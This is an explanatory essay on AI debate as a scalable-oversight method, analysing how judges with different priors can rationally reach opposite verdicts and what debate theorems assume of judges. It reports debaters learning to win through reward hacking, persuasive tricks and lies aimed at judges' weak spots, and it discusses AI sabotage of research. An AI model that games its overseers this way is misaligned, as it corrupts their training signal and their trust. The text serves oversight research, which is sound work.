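# AI debate and judges who rationally disagree about the same evidence

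## How an AI debate works and how two judges can rationally disagree about it

AI debate is a proposed method for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI system, decides which has won. Developers can then use the decision as feedback in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and later researchers have tried it with competitive student debaters, with language models and in full training runs.

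AI debate is a response to the difficulty of judging AI outputs. Much of the training of current language models relies on people who compare outputs and mark the better one, and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one, but a rater who reads a long piece of computer code may not know whether it will run. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system when people cannot efficiently judge its behaviour. Raters who cannot tell true answers from false but plausible ones will reward both, and training will not favour the true ones.

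### From question to verdict

A debate protocol is the set of rules that two debaters and a judge follow. In the original proposal, both debaters receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday, to which Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection, Bob wins. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each debater uses its turn to make the point that most damages the opponent's case. The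 transcript therefore follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran a fuller version with people in every role. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The judge first wrote down a probability for each of two answers, one of them correct. Both debaters posted opening statements at the same time, then everyone took turns. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge revised the probabilities and chose whether to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Under this rule, judges do best on average if they report their honest probabilities and stop when they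 expect to learn too little from another round to justify the penalty.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions that expert before deciding. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, the difference disappeared.

The case for debate depends on a claim in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend a false statement against an equally able opponent who is rewarded for exposing it, and the opponent needs to succeed on only one point. If the claim holds, a system that trains to win will learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question, though they also give a complexity-theoretic argument about what an idealised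 judge could achieve. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write that truthful arguments need a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and that under ideal conditions the judge would have neutral priors, where a prior is the probability that a judge gives a claim before the debate.

### From verdict to reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model by debate on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as Alice, then read that solution and wrote a critique as Bob. A weaker model, kept fixed throughout, read both and voted on whether Alice's final answer was correct. The team sampled this vote eight times. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, r, and Bob's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for bad formatting and excess length. For example,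 six of the eight votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Training made higher-reward behaviour more frequent.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. Bob's critique is there to make the reward accurate. Human judges don't have time to decide every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judges' verdicts. A model that predicts one person's verdicts well will also reproduce that person's prior.

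When Alice trained alone against the judge, her reward kept rising but her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding Bob as an adversary raised the peak by about two percentage points, and accuracy stayed there. Bob also learned tricks, such as using capital letters and talking about catastrophic flaws, and in early runs without a word limit he won on almost every problem. Training pushes debaters towards whatever persuades the judge, so it is important to know what persuades judges and why.

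### Two judges with one transcript

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a reasoner should revise a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, it amounts to this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

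The posterior odds are the odds a judge gives the claim after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the judge considers the evidence if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a program contains a security flaw, and two judges, Ruth and Omar, read the transcript. Ruth has seen many false alarms about programs of this kind, so she starts with a 10% probability that the flaw exists. Omar has seen several similar programs fail, so he starts at 60%. The debater arguing for a flaw produces a test result, and both judges think the debate as a whole is four times as likely to have gone this way if the flaw exists than if it doesn't. Ruth's odds go from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of about 31%. Omar's go from 3/2 to 6, about 86%. If each judge picks the more probable answer, Ruth rules that there is no flaw and Omar rules that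 there is one, even though they both applied Bayes' rule correctly and became more confident that the flaw exists.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a judge's probability above 50% if the judge's prior is above 20%. Two judges with priors of 10% and 60% reach opposite verdicts whenever the likelihood ratio they both assign to the evidence is between 2/3 and 9, a range that includes much ordinary argument. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise Ruth's probability to 64% and end the disagreement, but a debate of fixed length may finish before anyone presents it.

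The difference would matter a great deal in training. A reward based on verdicts goes to the debater who argued for the flaw if Omar is the judge, and to its opponent if Ruth is. Michael and colleagues instead scored their debaters by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for the debater's answer. Under this rule, the debater who argued for the flaw scores better with either judge than it would have if the judge had stayed at the prior, so the score preserves more of what the judges have in common.

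Ruth and Omar agree about the strength of the evidence, but judges can disagree about that too, because how evidence bears on a claim depends on their other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of medical tests, whose results count for or against a diagnosis only in light of assumptions about how each disorder affects the tests. An auxiliary belief is a belief like this, which is about something other than the claim but determines what the evidence means to a judge. A causal model is the judge's wider picture of which things influence which, and so of how the evidence came about. When judges can differ in their auxiliary beliefs and causal models as well as their priors, four outcomes are worth distinguishing.

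| Outcome | Priors | Likelihood ratios | Posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 40% and 60% | 4 and 4 | 73% and 86% |
| Divergent verdicts | 10% and 60% | 4 and 4 | 31% and 86% |
| Persistent disagreement | 10% and 60% | 1 and 4, for every new item | 10% permanently, and ever closer to 100% |
| Polarization | 50% and 50% | 4 and 1/4 | 80% and 20% |

- **Agreement:** two judges start on either side of even odds, accept the same test result and both rule that the program has a flaw.
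- **Divergent verdicts:** Ruth and Omar give opposite answers after the same transcript.
- **Persistent disagreement:** a judge is certain that the debaters invent their test results, so no number of further results moves her, while a judge who trusts them grows steadily surer.
- **Polarization:** the vendor publishes a reassuring audit. A judge who trusts auditors becomes less worried, and a judge who thinks vendors commission audits only after finding trouble becomes more worried.

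Judges can polarize without reaching different verdicts. Two judges who both start at 90% and read the evidence in opposite ways, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4, end at 97% and 69% and still give the same verdict.

Rational divergence means divergent verdicts from judges who each update correctly by Bayes' rule from their own priors and causal models.

### Errors of reasoning and differences of value

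Irving and colleagues raised a related worry in 2018. They asked whether any argument could change a judge's mind about a false statement the judge already believes, and noted that a debater may rely on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They attributed the danger to belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic, and suggested majority votes, training and better selection of judges. Ruth can reach her verdict without this bias. The AISI agenda classes idiosyncratic priors, along with cognitive biases and reasoning flaws, as systematic human error. That is reasonable from a developer's point of view, since a wrong verdict spoils the training signal whatever its cause. But practice in logic would not change Ruth's verdict. She would need more evidence, or a reason to think her experience of false alarms does not apply.

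*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which judges made actual errors of reasoning. The researchers used language models to generate 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, they had one side's speeches rewritten to exploit a weakness in the reader, using anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or length. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Jargon is not evidence of a suspect's guilt, so a judge who is swayed by it has given it the wrong likelihood ratio. The figure is an imperfect measure of error, because the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which could fairly sway a careful reader, and because none of the four techniques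 had a statistically significant effect on its own.

An observer can't tell which kind of case it is from the verdict alone, and would also need to know the judge's prior and reasons. Ruth's 31% follows from a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 4. A judge who went from 60% to 31% must have treated the same transcript as evidence against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.3. That judge may have made a mistake, or may hold an auxiliary belief that justifies the reading.

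Judges who agree on every fact can also disagree because they value different things. Two people may accept that Bali is warmer and that the passport will come in time, but one may prefer glaciers. Or two judges may both put the chance of a security flaw at 31%, but the one responsible for a hospital's computers will call the program unsafe because a missed flaw would do so much harm. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, treats plural and contested values as one bottleneck in human supervision and biased judgement as another. Rational divergence is different because it concerns questions that have a correct answer, even if no one can see it yet.

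On such a question, two opposite verdicts cannot both be right, so a judge can update correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. Debate needs verdicts that track the truth. A verdict tracks the truth if it is likely to be correct and would have been different had the correct answer been different. A judge can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose one program in a hundred has a flaw, and a judge starts with a 1% probability that a given program is flawed and never sees evidence with a likelihood ratio above 50 in favor of a flaw. She will always rule "no flaw" and be right 99% of the time. She would give the same verdicts if every program were flawed, so a debater trained with her as judge would have no reason to find the flaws that exist.

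### What a single judge conceals

With only one judge per debate, the developer can't tell whether the verdict depended on the transcript or on the judge's prior, because there is no other judge's verdict to compare it with. The eight votes in the DeepMind experiment don't help, since they all come from one model reading one transcript. Combining them reduces the effect of randomness in that model's answers, but a skewed prior would affect all eight.

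Experimental design can also hide the problem. Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories so that judges could not draw on prior knowledge, and in 91% of their debates the judge's prior was between 45% and 55%. Two judges with priors of 45% and 55% who agree on the likelihood ratio will reach opposite verdicts only if that ratio is between about 0.8 and 1.2, meaning that the debate provided almost no evidence either way. The design was a sensible way to measure whether debate conveys information, but we can learn little from it about questions on which judges already have opinions.

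Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that existing debate experiments used a single judge per debate, and they sorted their own judges by prior belief. In one test they instructed copies of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic, then gave both groups the same debate transcripts. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among copies with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those with the false belief. The changes are small and the beliefs were artificial, but the same transcripts widened the gap in accuracy between the groups while average accuracy across both barely changed. Human judges' accuracy in the same study rose from 41% to 58% after a debate.

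Debate might therefore depend on the assumption that competent judges who hear the same arguments will come to agree, though its users seldom state this. Does the method need that assumption? If judges can reason well and still disagree, what must a judge believe, and how must she weigh what the debaters tell her, for her verdict to be right?

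## What the mathematical proofs about debate require of the judge

In mathematical proofs about debate, the debaters split a hard question into smaller ones, then split one of those, and so on until they reach a question the judge can answer without help. This is called a leaf question because the splits form a tree and the judge looks only at the end of one branch. The main requirement on the judge is that she answer leaf questions correctly. If she does, and further conditions on the debaters hold, honesty is a winning strategy. The theorems don't cover how the judge reaches her answers or whether another competent judge would give the same ones.

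*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change that one debater wrote and the other reviews. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, the coder traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge now only has to check which version is installed. Ruth and Omar, the two judges who started with different priors about security flaws, would agree on that. They might disagree if they instead had to decide whether a study has a serious methodological flaw, and some of the theorems are meant to cover such questions too.

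### A judge chosen to fit the question

Irving and colleagues proved the first of these theorems in 2018. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the statement's length. On its own, H can settle only fairly easy questions. It can settle harder ones if an AI system, Alice, supplies a proof for it to check, and harder ones still if a second system, Bob, can reply. If Alice makes one statement, x, and Bob makes one statement, y, Alice wins the debate on question q when:

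there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = true

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, either the two half-counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it the same way, and after twenty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and whether that last number is prime.

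Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a judge with whom perfect debaters will solve it, but they do not show that perfect debaters will lead every judge to the truth. With a given judge, debate produces the answer that her own leaf answers imply. If a judge counts 1 as a prime number, a debater who gives her the standard total will lose, because Bob will follow the splits down to the number 1 and she will rule for him. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". They argue that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

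### Debaters with limited computing power

Perfect debaters would need unlimited computing power, so later researchers looked for protocols in which an honest debater can win with realistic resources. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem alone would take. In one of them, Alice writes out her whole chain of reasoning, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of questions the judge must answer does not grow with the length of the reasoning. The paper represents human judgement as an oracle, which means that an algorithm can send it a question and receive an answer but can't look inside.

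Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. For example, the computation behind an answer might be a circuit of about a million simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs, which is 23 bits in total. More generally, the judge needs to read at most three bits more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates.

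Human supervision would take little work if the judge only had to check one disputed step, but the whole verdict could then depend on that one answer. Any two competent judges will agree about a logic gate. But if the disputed step calls for judgement, two judges who differ only on that step can reach opposite verdicts about an argument of a million steps.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues does allow for people who disagree. In its example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. One debater, Alice, leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If the other debater, Bob, objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

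Here the correct leaf answer is a percentage, so the raters don't have to agree. But the model treats each answer as an independent random draw, as if a rater's opinion of one study were unrelated to their opinion of the next. Suppose a conclusion requires three studies from one laboratory to be sound, and half the raters trust the laboratory while half do not. Three independent draws will all be favourable one time in eight, so the protocol would reject the conclusion, even though half the raters would accept it if each answered all three questions. The paper also leaves open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

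### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it came up in experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it in their 2025 paper with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. Bob can run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

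In prover-estimator debate, the protocol the paper proposes, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, the judge answers a leaf question, and Alice gains only if Bob's probability was off in the direction she named. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither debater knows which, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw this way, because whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, and Bob is then off by only ten percentage points, or by about one if she hides the flaw again in the next round.

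However, Bob can also defeat a good argument by doubting many of its subclaims a little. The authors therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make only a small difference to the conclusion. A long mathematical proof may fail this condition, because one false line can ruin it. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and then became co-authors, and the July 2026 version has the corrected theorem.

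This protocol defines the correct answer to a leaf question as the answer the oracle gives. The proof that an honest Alice can win depends on this definition. Bob may misstate his probabilities for many rounds, but either he returns to the truth, which exposes the inconsistency, or the judge's answer exposes him at the end. If the judge is wrong about the leaf question, her answer may count against the honest debater instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in human judgement to future work.

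### Two judges and 99 papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition but uses a simpler protocol. In its example, people will accept a statistical assumption if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them qualify. Her conclusion that a majority qualify is false only if at most 49 do, in which case at least 17 of her 66 must be bad. Instead of reading them all, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random for the judge to check, which has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false conclusion. Ten such checks would expose it about 95% of the time.

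If Alice claimed that exactly 50 papers qualify, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion and Bob would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let Bob object to such fragile arguments. They measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. For a majority vote, ρ is the number of papers on the winning side divided by the number that would have to change sides to alter the result. In the first case ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and in the second it is 50. The protocol sets a limit on ρ, and Alice loses immediately if her argument exceeds it.

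A debate may have several levels, since establishing whether a paper qualifies may take further argument. With a limit of 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, so about 190 repetitions would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything could take 99³ leaf questions, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, as they note all earlier theory of debate has done. Some proofs about computer programs get around this kind of limit by using the program's code, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

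Their protocol has only one judge. As an illustration that goes beyond their paper, suppose that Ruth accepts all 66 papers and no others, while Omar rejects 30 of the 66 because he distrusts a method those 30 share. (Such auxiliary beliefs are a common reason for judges to give different leaf answers.) Omar accepts 36 of the 99 papers, which is not a majority. Alice's claim is therefore false by his standard, and each random check has a 45% chance of exposing it, so Bob will almost certainly win after enough repetitions. The claim is true by Ruth's standard, and no check will count against it. The protocol's guarantee holds for each judge, even though they reach opposite verdicts.

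If Omar rejects 16 or fewer of the papers, he still accepts at least 50, and the claim is true by both judges' standards.

| Papers Omar rejects, of the 66 | Papers he accepts, of the 99 | Is Alice's claim true by his standard? | ρ of an honest argument made to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | Yes | 3.9 |
| 10 | 56 | Yes | 8 |
| 16 | 50 | Yes | 50 |
| 17 | 49 | No | 50 |
| 30 | 36 | No | 4.5 |

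For the verdict to stay the same too, Alice must adapt her list to Omar, and the limit on ρ must be high enough. Suppose he rejects 16 of the 66 papers on Ruth's list. If Alice shows him the full list, about a quarter of random checks will land on a paper he rejects, and she can lose even though her conclusion is true by his standard. If she lists only the 50 papers he accepts, she exceeds any limit below 50. With a limit of 5, an honest Alice cannot stay within the limit when the judge rejects between 5 and 28 of the papers, so this argument gives that judge no usable verdict.

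This kind of disagreement can eliminate the training signal. If Omar rejects 30 papers, and a developer assigns half the debates to him and half to Ruth, Alice will win about half the time whichever answer she gives, so she has no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

Judges can also disagree about how to combine the subclaims. Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree on the rule from the start, and their example uses a majority vote. But a judge who knows that 40 of the 66 papers analyse the same data may want to count them as one paper, and a judge who suspects that journals reject negative results may not trust a majority at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a blog post about using AI to do alignment research, warns that debate may not work because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

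### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

An honest debater in these protocols must be able to predict the judge's leaf answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters could learn to do this during training. The debaters know a set of possible judges, but not which one they face. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer, debate and hear the verdict, but they are never told the true answer.

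Lechner and colleagues say that a judge validates an answer if the debater who proposes it can win whatever the opponent replies. A valid judge validates exactly one answer to every question, and therefore exactly one hypothesis, meaning a complete set of answers. If two valid judges validate different answers to the same question, at most one of them is validating the true answer.

However, two judges can validate the same hypothesis without agreeing about every transcript. In one of the paper's examples, each debater has two possible arguments, so each question has four possible transcripts, and each judge gets one of them wrong. Two judges who get different transcripts wrong will disagree about those transcripts. But a debater who knows which judge it faces can always avoid the transcript that judge gets wrong and win with the correct answer. So when judges disagree about a single transcript,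 the cause may be poor debating, and they might agree if each heard the best arguments.

Lechner and colleagues also consider what happens when some verdicts are wrong. Let d be the number of wrong answers that the best learner would give in the worst case if every verdict were sound. They prove that for some sets of judges, k wrong verdicts force every learner to give on the order of d × k wrong answers.

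The proof uses a single yes-or-no question, which the debaters face repeatedly. The judge either never says "yes" or says it only when she hears one particular argument out of 4d. If all verdicts are sound, the debaters can try two new arguments in each round and learn the answer within 2d rounds. Until then, they alternate between answering "yes" and "no", so they make d mistakes. If an adversary can turn the first k "yes" verdicts into "no", the debaters have to try each argument more than k times before they can rule it out. When d and k are both 10, they make about 100 mistakes on average in the first 400 rounds, so wrong verdicts in at most 2.5% of rounds lead to wrong answers in about 25%.

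Errors in the feedback do much less damage in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess except in the k corrupted rounds. The number of mistakes is at most k plus a term of the order of √(kL) + L, where L measures how hard the set of hypotheses is to learn. The errors add to the learner's mistakes instead of multiplying them. If d and L are both 10 and there are 1,000 errors, the leading term is about 1,000 mistakes for ordinary learning and about 10,000 for debate.

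A careful judge with a different standard can do the same damage as a careless one. If a developer wants the debaters to learn Ruth's answers but Omar judges one debate in forty, his verdicts are errors wherever they differ from hers, however well he reasons. The authors constructed this worst case for their proof, and they don't estimate d for real judges. They also show that a randomised strategy can keep the expected number of mistakes to 16 × d × k for any set of judges.

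The debaters' incentives can lead to wrong answers even if every verdict is sound. In another example from the paper, a debater can win with a wrong answer and a weak argument if the opponent does not contest it. If both debaters only minimise their worst-case losses, the opponent has no reason to contest it, because the opponent could lose every round whatever it did. The proposed answers can then be wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average, while their proposer expects to lose no more than 1.5 debates in total. Lechner and colleagues suggest penalising the opponent only for debates it could have won, which reduces the expected number of wrong answers in this example to at most 1.5.

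### When truth-telling wins with a Bayesian judge

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives the judge a prior instead of a fixed set of leaf answers. It proposes evaluating a debate protocol by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. In its simplest model, feature debate, the world is a list of features. The debaters state their answers and take turns revealing features, which they cannot misreport. The judge updates her prior on the features she has seen, and the debater whose answer is closest to her final estimate wins.

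Telling the truth wins if the debaters have time to reveal every feature that matters, but it can lose if they do not. Suppose the question is whether an even number of ten switches are on, and the debate ends after the debaters have revealed six of them. A judge who thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off will still give a 50% chance that the number is even, so a debater who answers "50%" will beat one who gives the true answer.

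Two judges with different priors about the four hidden switches can reach confident and opposite verdicts after seeing the same six switches, which is worse than remaining undecided. This happens if one judge is almost sure that all four are off and the other is almost sure that exactly one is on. They would agree if they saw all ten.

### What a safety case assumes about human error

In a safety case, a developer argues, with evidence, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. In this hypothetical case, the developer trains the system by prover-estimator debate, and the judge is a model that simulates human judgement.

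Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impractically large computation that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and put every leaf question to the simulated judge. The developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation, and that those answers are mostly true. Theorems about debate can help show the first, but the second depends largely on the judge. Buhl and colleagues assume that the systematic error in people's leaf answers is limited, and that the simulation does not add much more. They expect random errors to cancel out during training.

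The simulated judgement can be an average or a sample of several people's judgements, so the safety case does not require everyone to agree. If the judges' errors are independent and scattered around the correct answer, sampling more judges helps. But if half of the judges share Omar's distrust of a method, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how many people distrust it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 blog post, draws a similar distinction. It models human judgement as a function that gives a probability distribution over answers to each question. A protocol can correct for the noise by taking enough samples, but the safety argument must also cover cases where people are systematically wrong.

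Debaters may also learn to exploit systematic errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), the paper accompanying the blog post on correlated evidence, argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Irving and colleagues found a small example of this in 2018. Their judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59% of the time, and its errors were spread fairly widely. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the honest debater won 89% of the time. The successful lies, however, were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, where the judge was weakest. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues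 think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to the gap that rules out an 8.

Buhl and colleagues try to limit the problem by restricting their safety case to empirical and conceptual questions about AI research. They exclude value judgements and expect people to have less systematic bias about the remaining questions. Even so, they consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the argument. They also note that a debater might define a term one way in one subclaim and another way elsewhere, and that judges who see only leaf questions might miss the inconsistency.

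A developer can use a theorem to work out how many leaf questions to ask and how much error in the leaf answers an argument can tolerate. But the theorem takes the leaf answers as given, so it can't establish whether Ruth or Omar is right about the 30 papers. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics questions, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. A developer could also put the same leaf questions to several judges and count how often they differ. In the 99-paper example, Alice's claim remains true by a second judge's standard if that judge rejects at most 16 of her 66 papers, or about 24%. A low rate of disagreement would suggest that the answer doesn't depend on which judge the developer picked, though judges who all make the same mistake would also rarely disagree.

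## Theorems on when judges with different priors come to agree

If Ruth and Omar disagree after reading one transcript, they might come to agree through a longer debate or by comparing their probabilities. Theorems from statistics and economics show when each method works. Most of them cover cases with unlimited evidence or a long conversation, so we first calculate how a few pieces of evidence can affect the disagreement.

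### How far a short debate moves a sceptical judge

With independent pieces of evidence, a judge multiplies her odds by each likelihood ratio (LR) in turn. In logarithms this becomes addition:

log(final odds) = log(prior odds) + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

Two judges who assign the same likelihood ratios to the evidence add the same amounts to their log-odds, so the gap between their log-odds never changes. Omar's odds on the security flaw were 13.5 times Ruth's before the debate (3/2 against 1/9) and 13.5 times hers after it (6 against 4/9). More evidence can still bring their probabilities close together, because when both are near 0 or both are near 1, the same gap in log-odds is a tiny gap in probability.

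Suppose two judges read a series of items that each have a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Items read | Judge who starts at 1% | Judge who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 75% |
| 3 | 21% | 96% |
| 5 | 71% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 96% | 99.95% |

The sceptical judge needs five items before she sides with the claim and seven to reach about 96%, which the other judge reaches after three. If an honest debater lands one such item per round, a three-round debate ends with the judges at 21% and 96%. The gap between them is then 75 percentage points, up from 49 at the start. Each item would need a likelihood ratio of more than 4.6 to bring the sceptic above 50% in three rounds, and about 13 to bring her to 96%.

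A real debate will often provide less evidence. A rebuttal with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 cancels one of the items, and three quotations from the same document are not independent, so the second and third add less than the first.

Letting the judge choose when to stop may not help either. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, a judge who starts at 1% and reports it honestly expects a score of about −0.08. Becoming completely certain would raise that only to 0, and each extra round subtracts 0.05, so she would usually stop at the first opportunity. Most of their judges started near 50%, where this problem does not arise. On questions where people hold strong opinions, the rule would most discourage the judges who need the most evidence from asking for it.

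### Unlimited shared evidence

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem on merging of opinions in 1962. Let P and Q be two judges' probabilities for every event in question, and let Pₙ and Qₙ be their probabilities after n items of shared evidence. The distance between the judges, d(Pₙ, Qₙ), is the largest gap between their probabilities for any single event. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give the theorem in roughly this form:

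if P(A) = 0 for every event A with Q(A) = 0, then P assigns probability 1 to d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0

The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that the first judge gives no probability to anything the second has ruled out. It also requires that both judges see the same evidence, and that this evidence accumulates until it settles every question they have. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that both judges will expect to agree if absolute continuity holds in both directions.

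Two judges can satisfy absolute continuity even if one starts at 1% and the other at 99%. But a judge who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance violates it if the other judge gives that event zero probability, even though their opinions are nearly the same.

The theorem doesn't specify how many items the judges must see before they are close to agreement. It also describes what a judge expects according to her own prior. Nielsen and Stewart cite the philosopher Clark Glymour's complaint that a related theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will.

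### Judges who disagree about what is possible

Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when the judges agree about which finite bodies of evidence are possible, but absolute continuity fails for some events that only an infinite amount of evidence could settle. They split the first judge's probabilities into two parts:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

Suppose the first judge's prior is P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ, with δ between 0 and 1, and the second judge's prior is Q. Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, while Pˢ gives probability 1 to an event to which Q gives probability 0. The first judge must then assign probability δ to merging with the second and probability 1 − δ to their ending up at the maximum possible distance, so she gives probability 0 to their settling anywhere in between.

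For example, suppose the question is whether a program will ever crash, and the evidence is an endless series of test runs. Omar thinks the program has a fixed chance of crashing on each run and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, which gives zero probability to its never crashing. Ruth gives a 30% probability to its never crashing and otherwise agrees with Omar, so δ is 0.7. One crash would bring them into exact agreement. But after 100 clean runs, Ruth is about 98% sure that the program will never crash, while Omar's probability is still zero and will stay zero however many clean runs follow. Before the tests, Ruth gives a 30% probability to their never merging. Omar is certain that they will merge, because he gives zero probability to the only case in which they don't.

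Even after those 100 runs, Ruth and Omar would both assign at least a 99% probability to the next run being clean. They disagree about a claim that no finite number of runs can prove. A debate about whether an AI system will ever misbehave could have the same form.

Nielsen and Stewart see no good argument that rationality requires absolute continuity, though it would be convenient if it did. When there are enough possibilities, every judge has to give some of them zero probability, and no general principle determines which.

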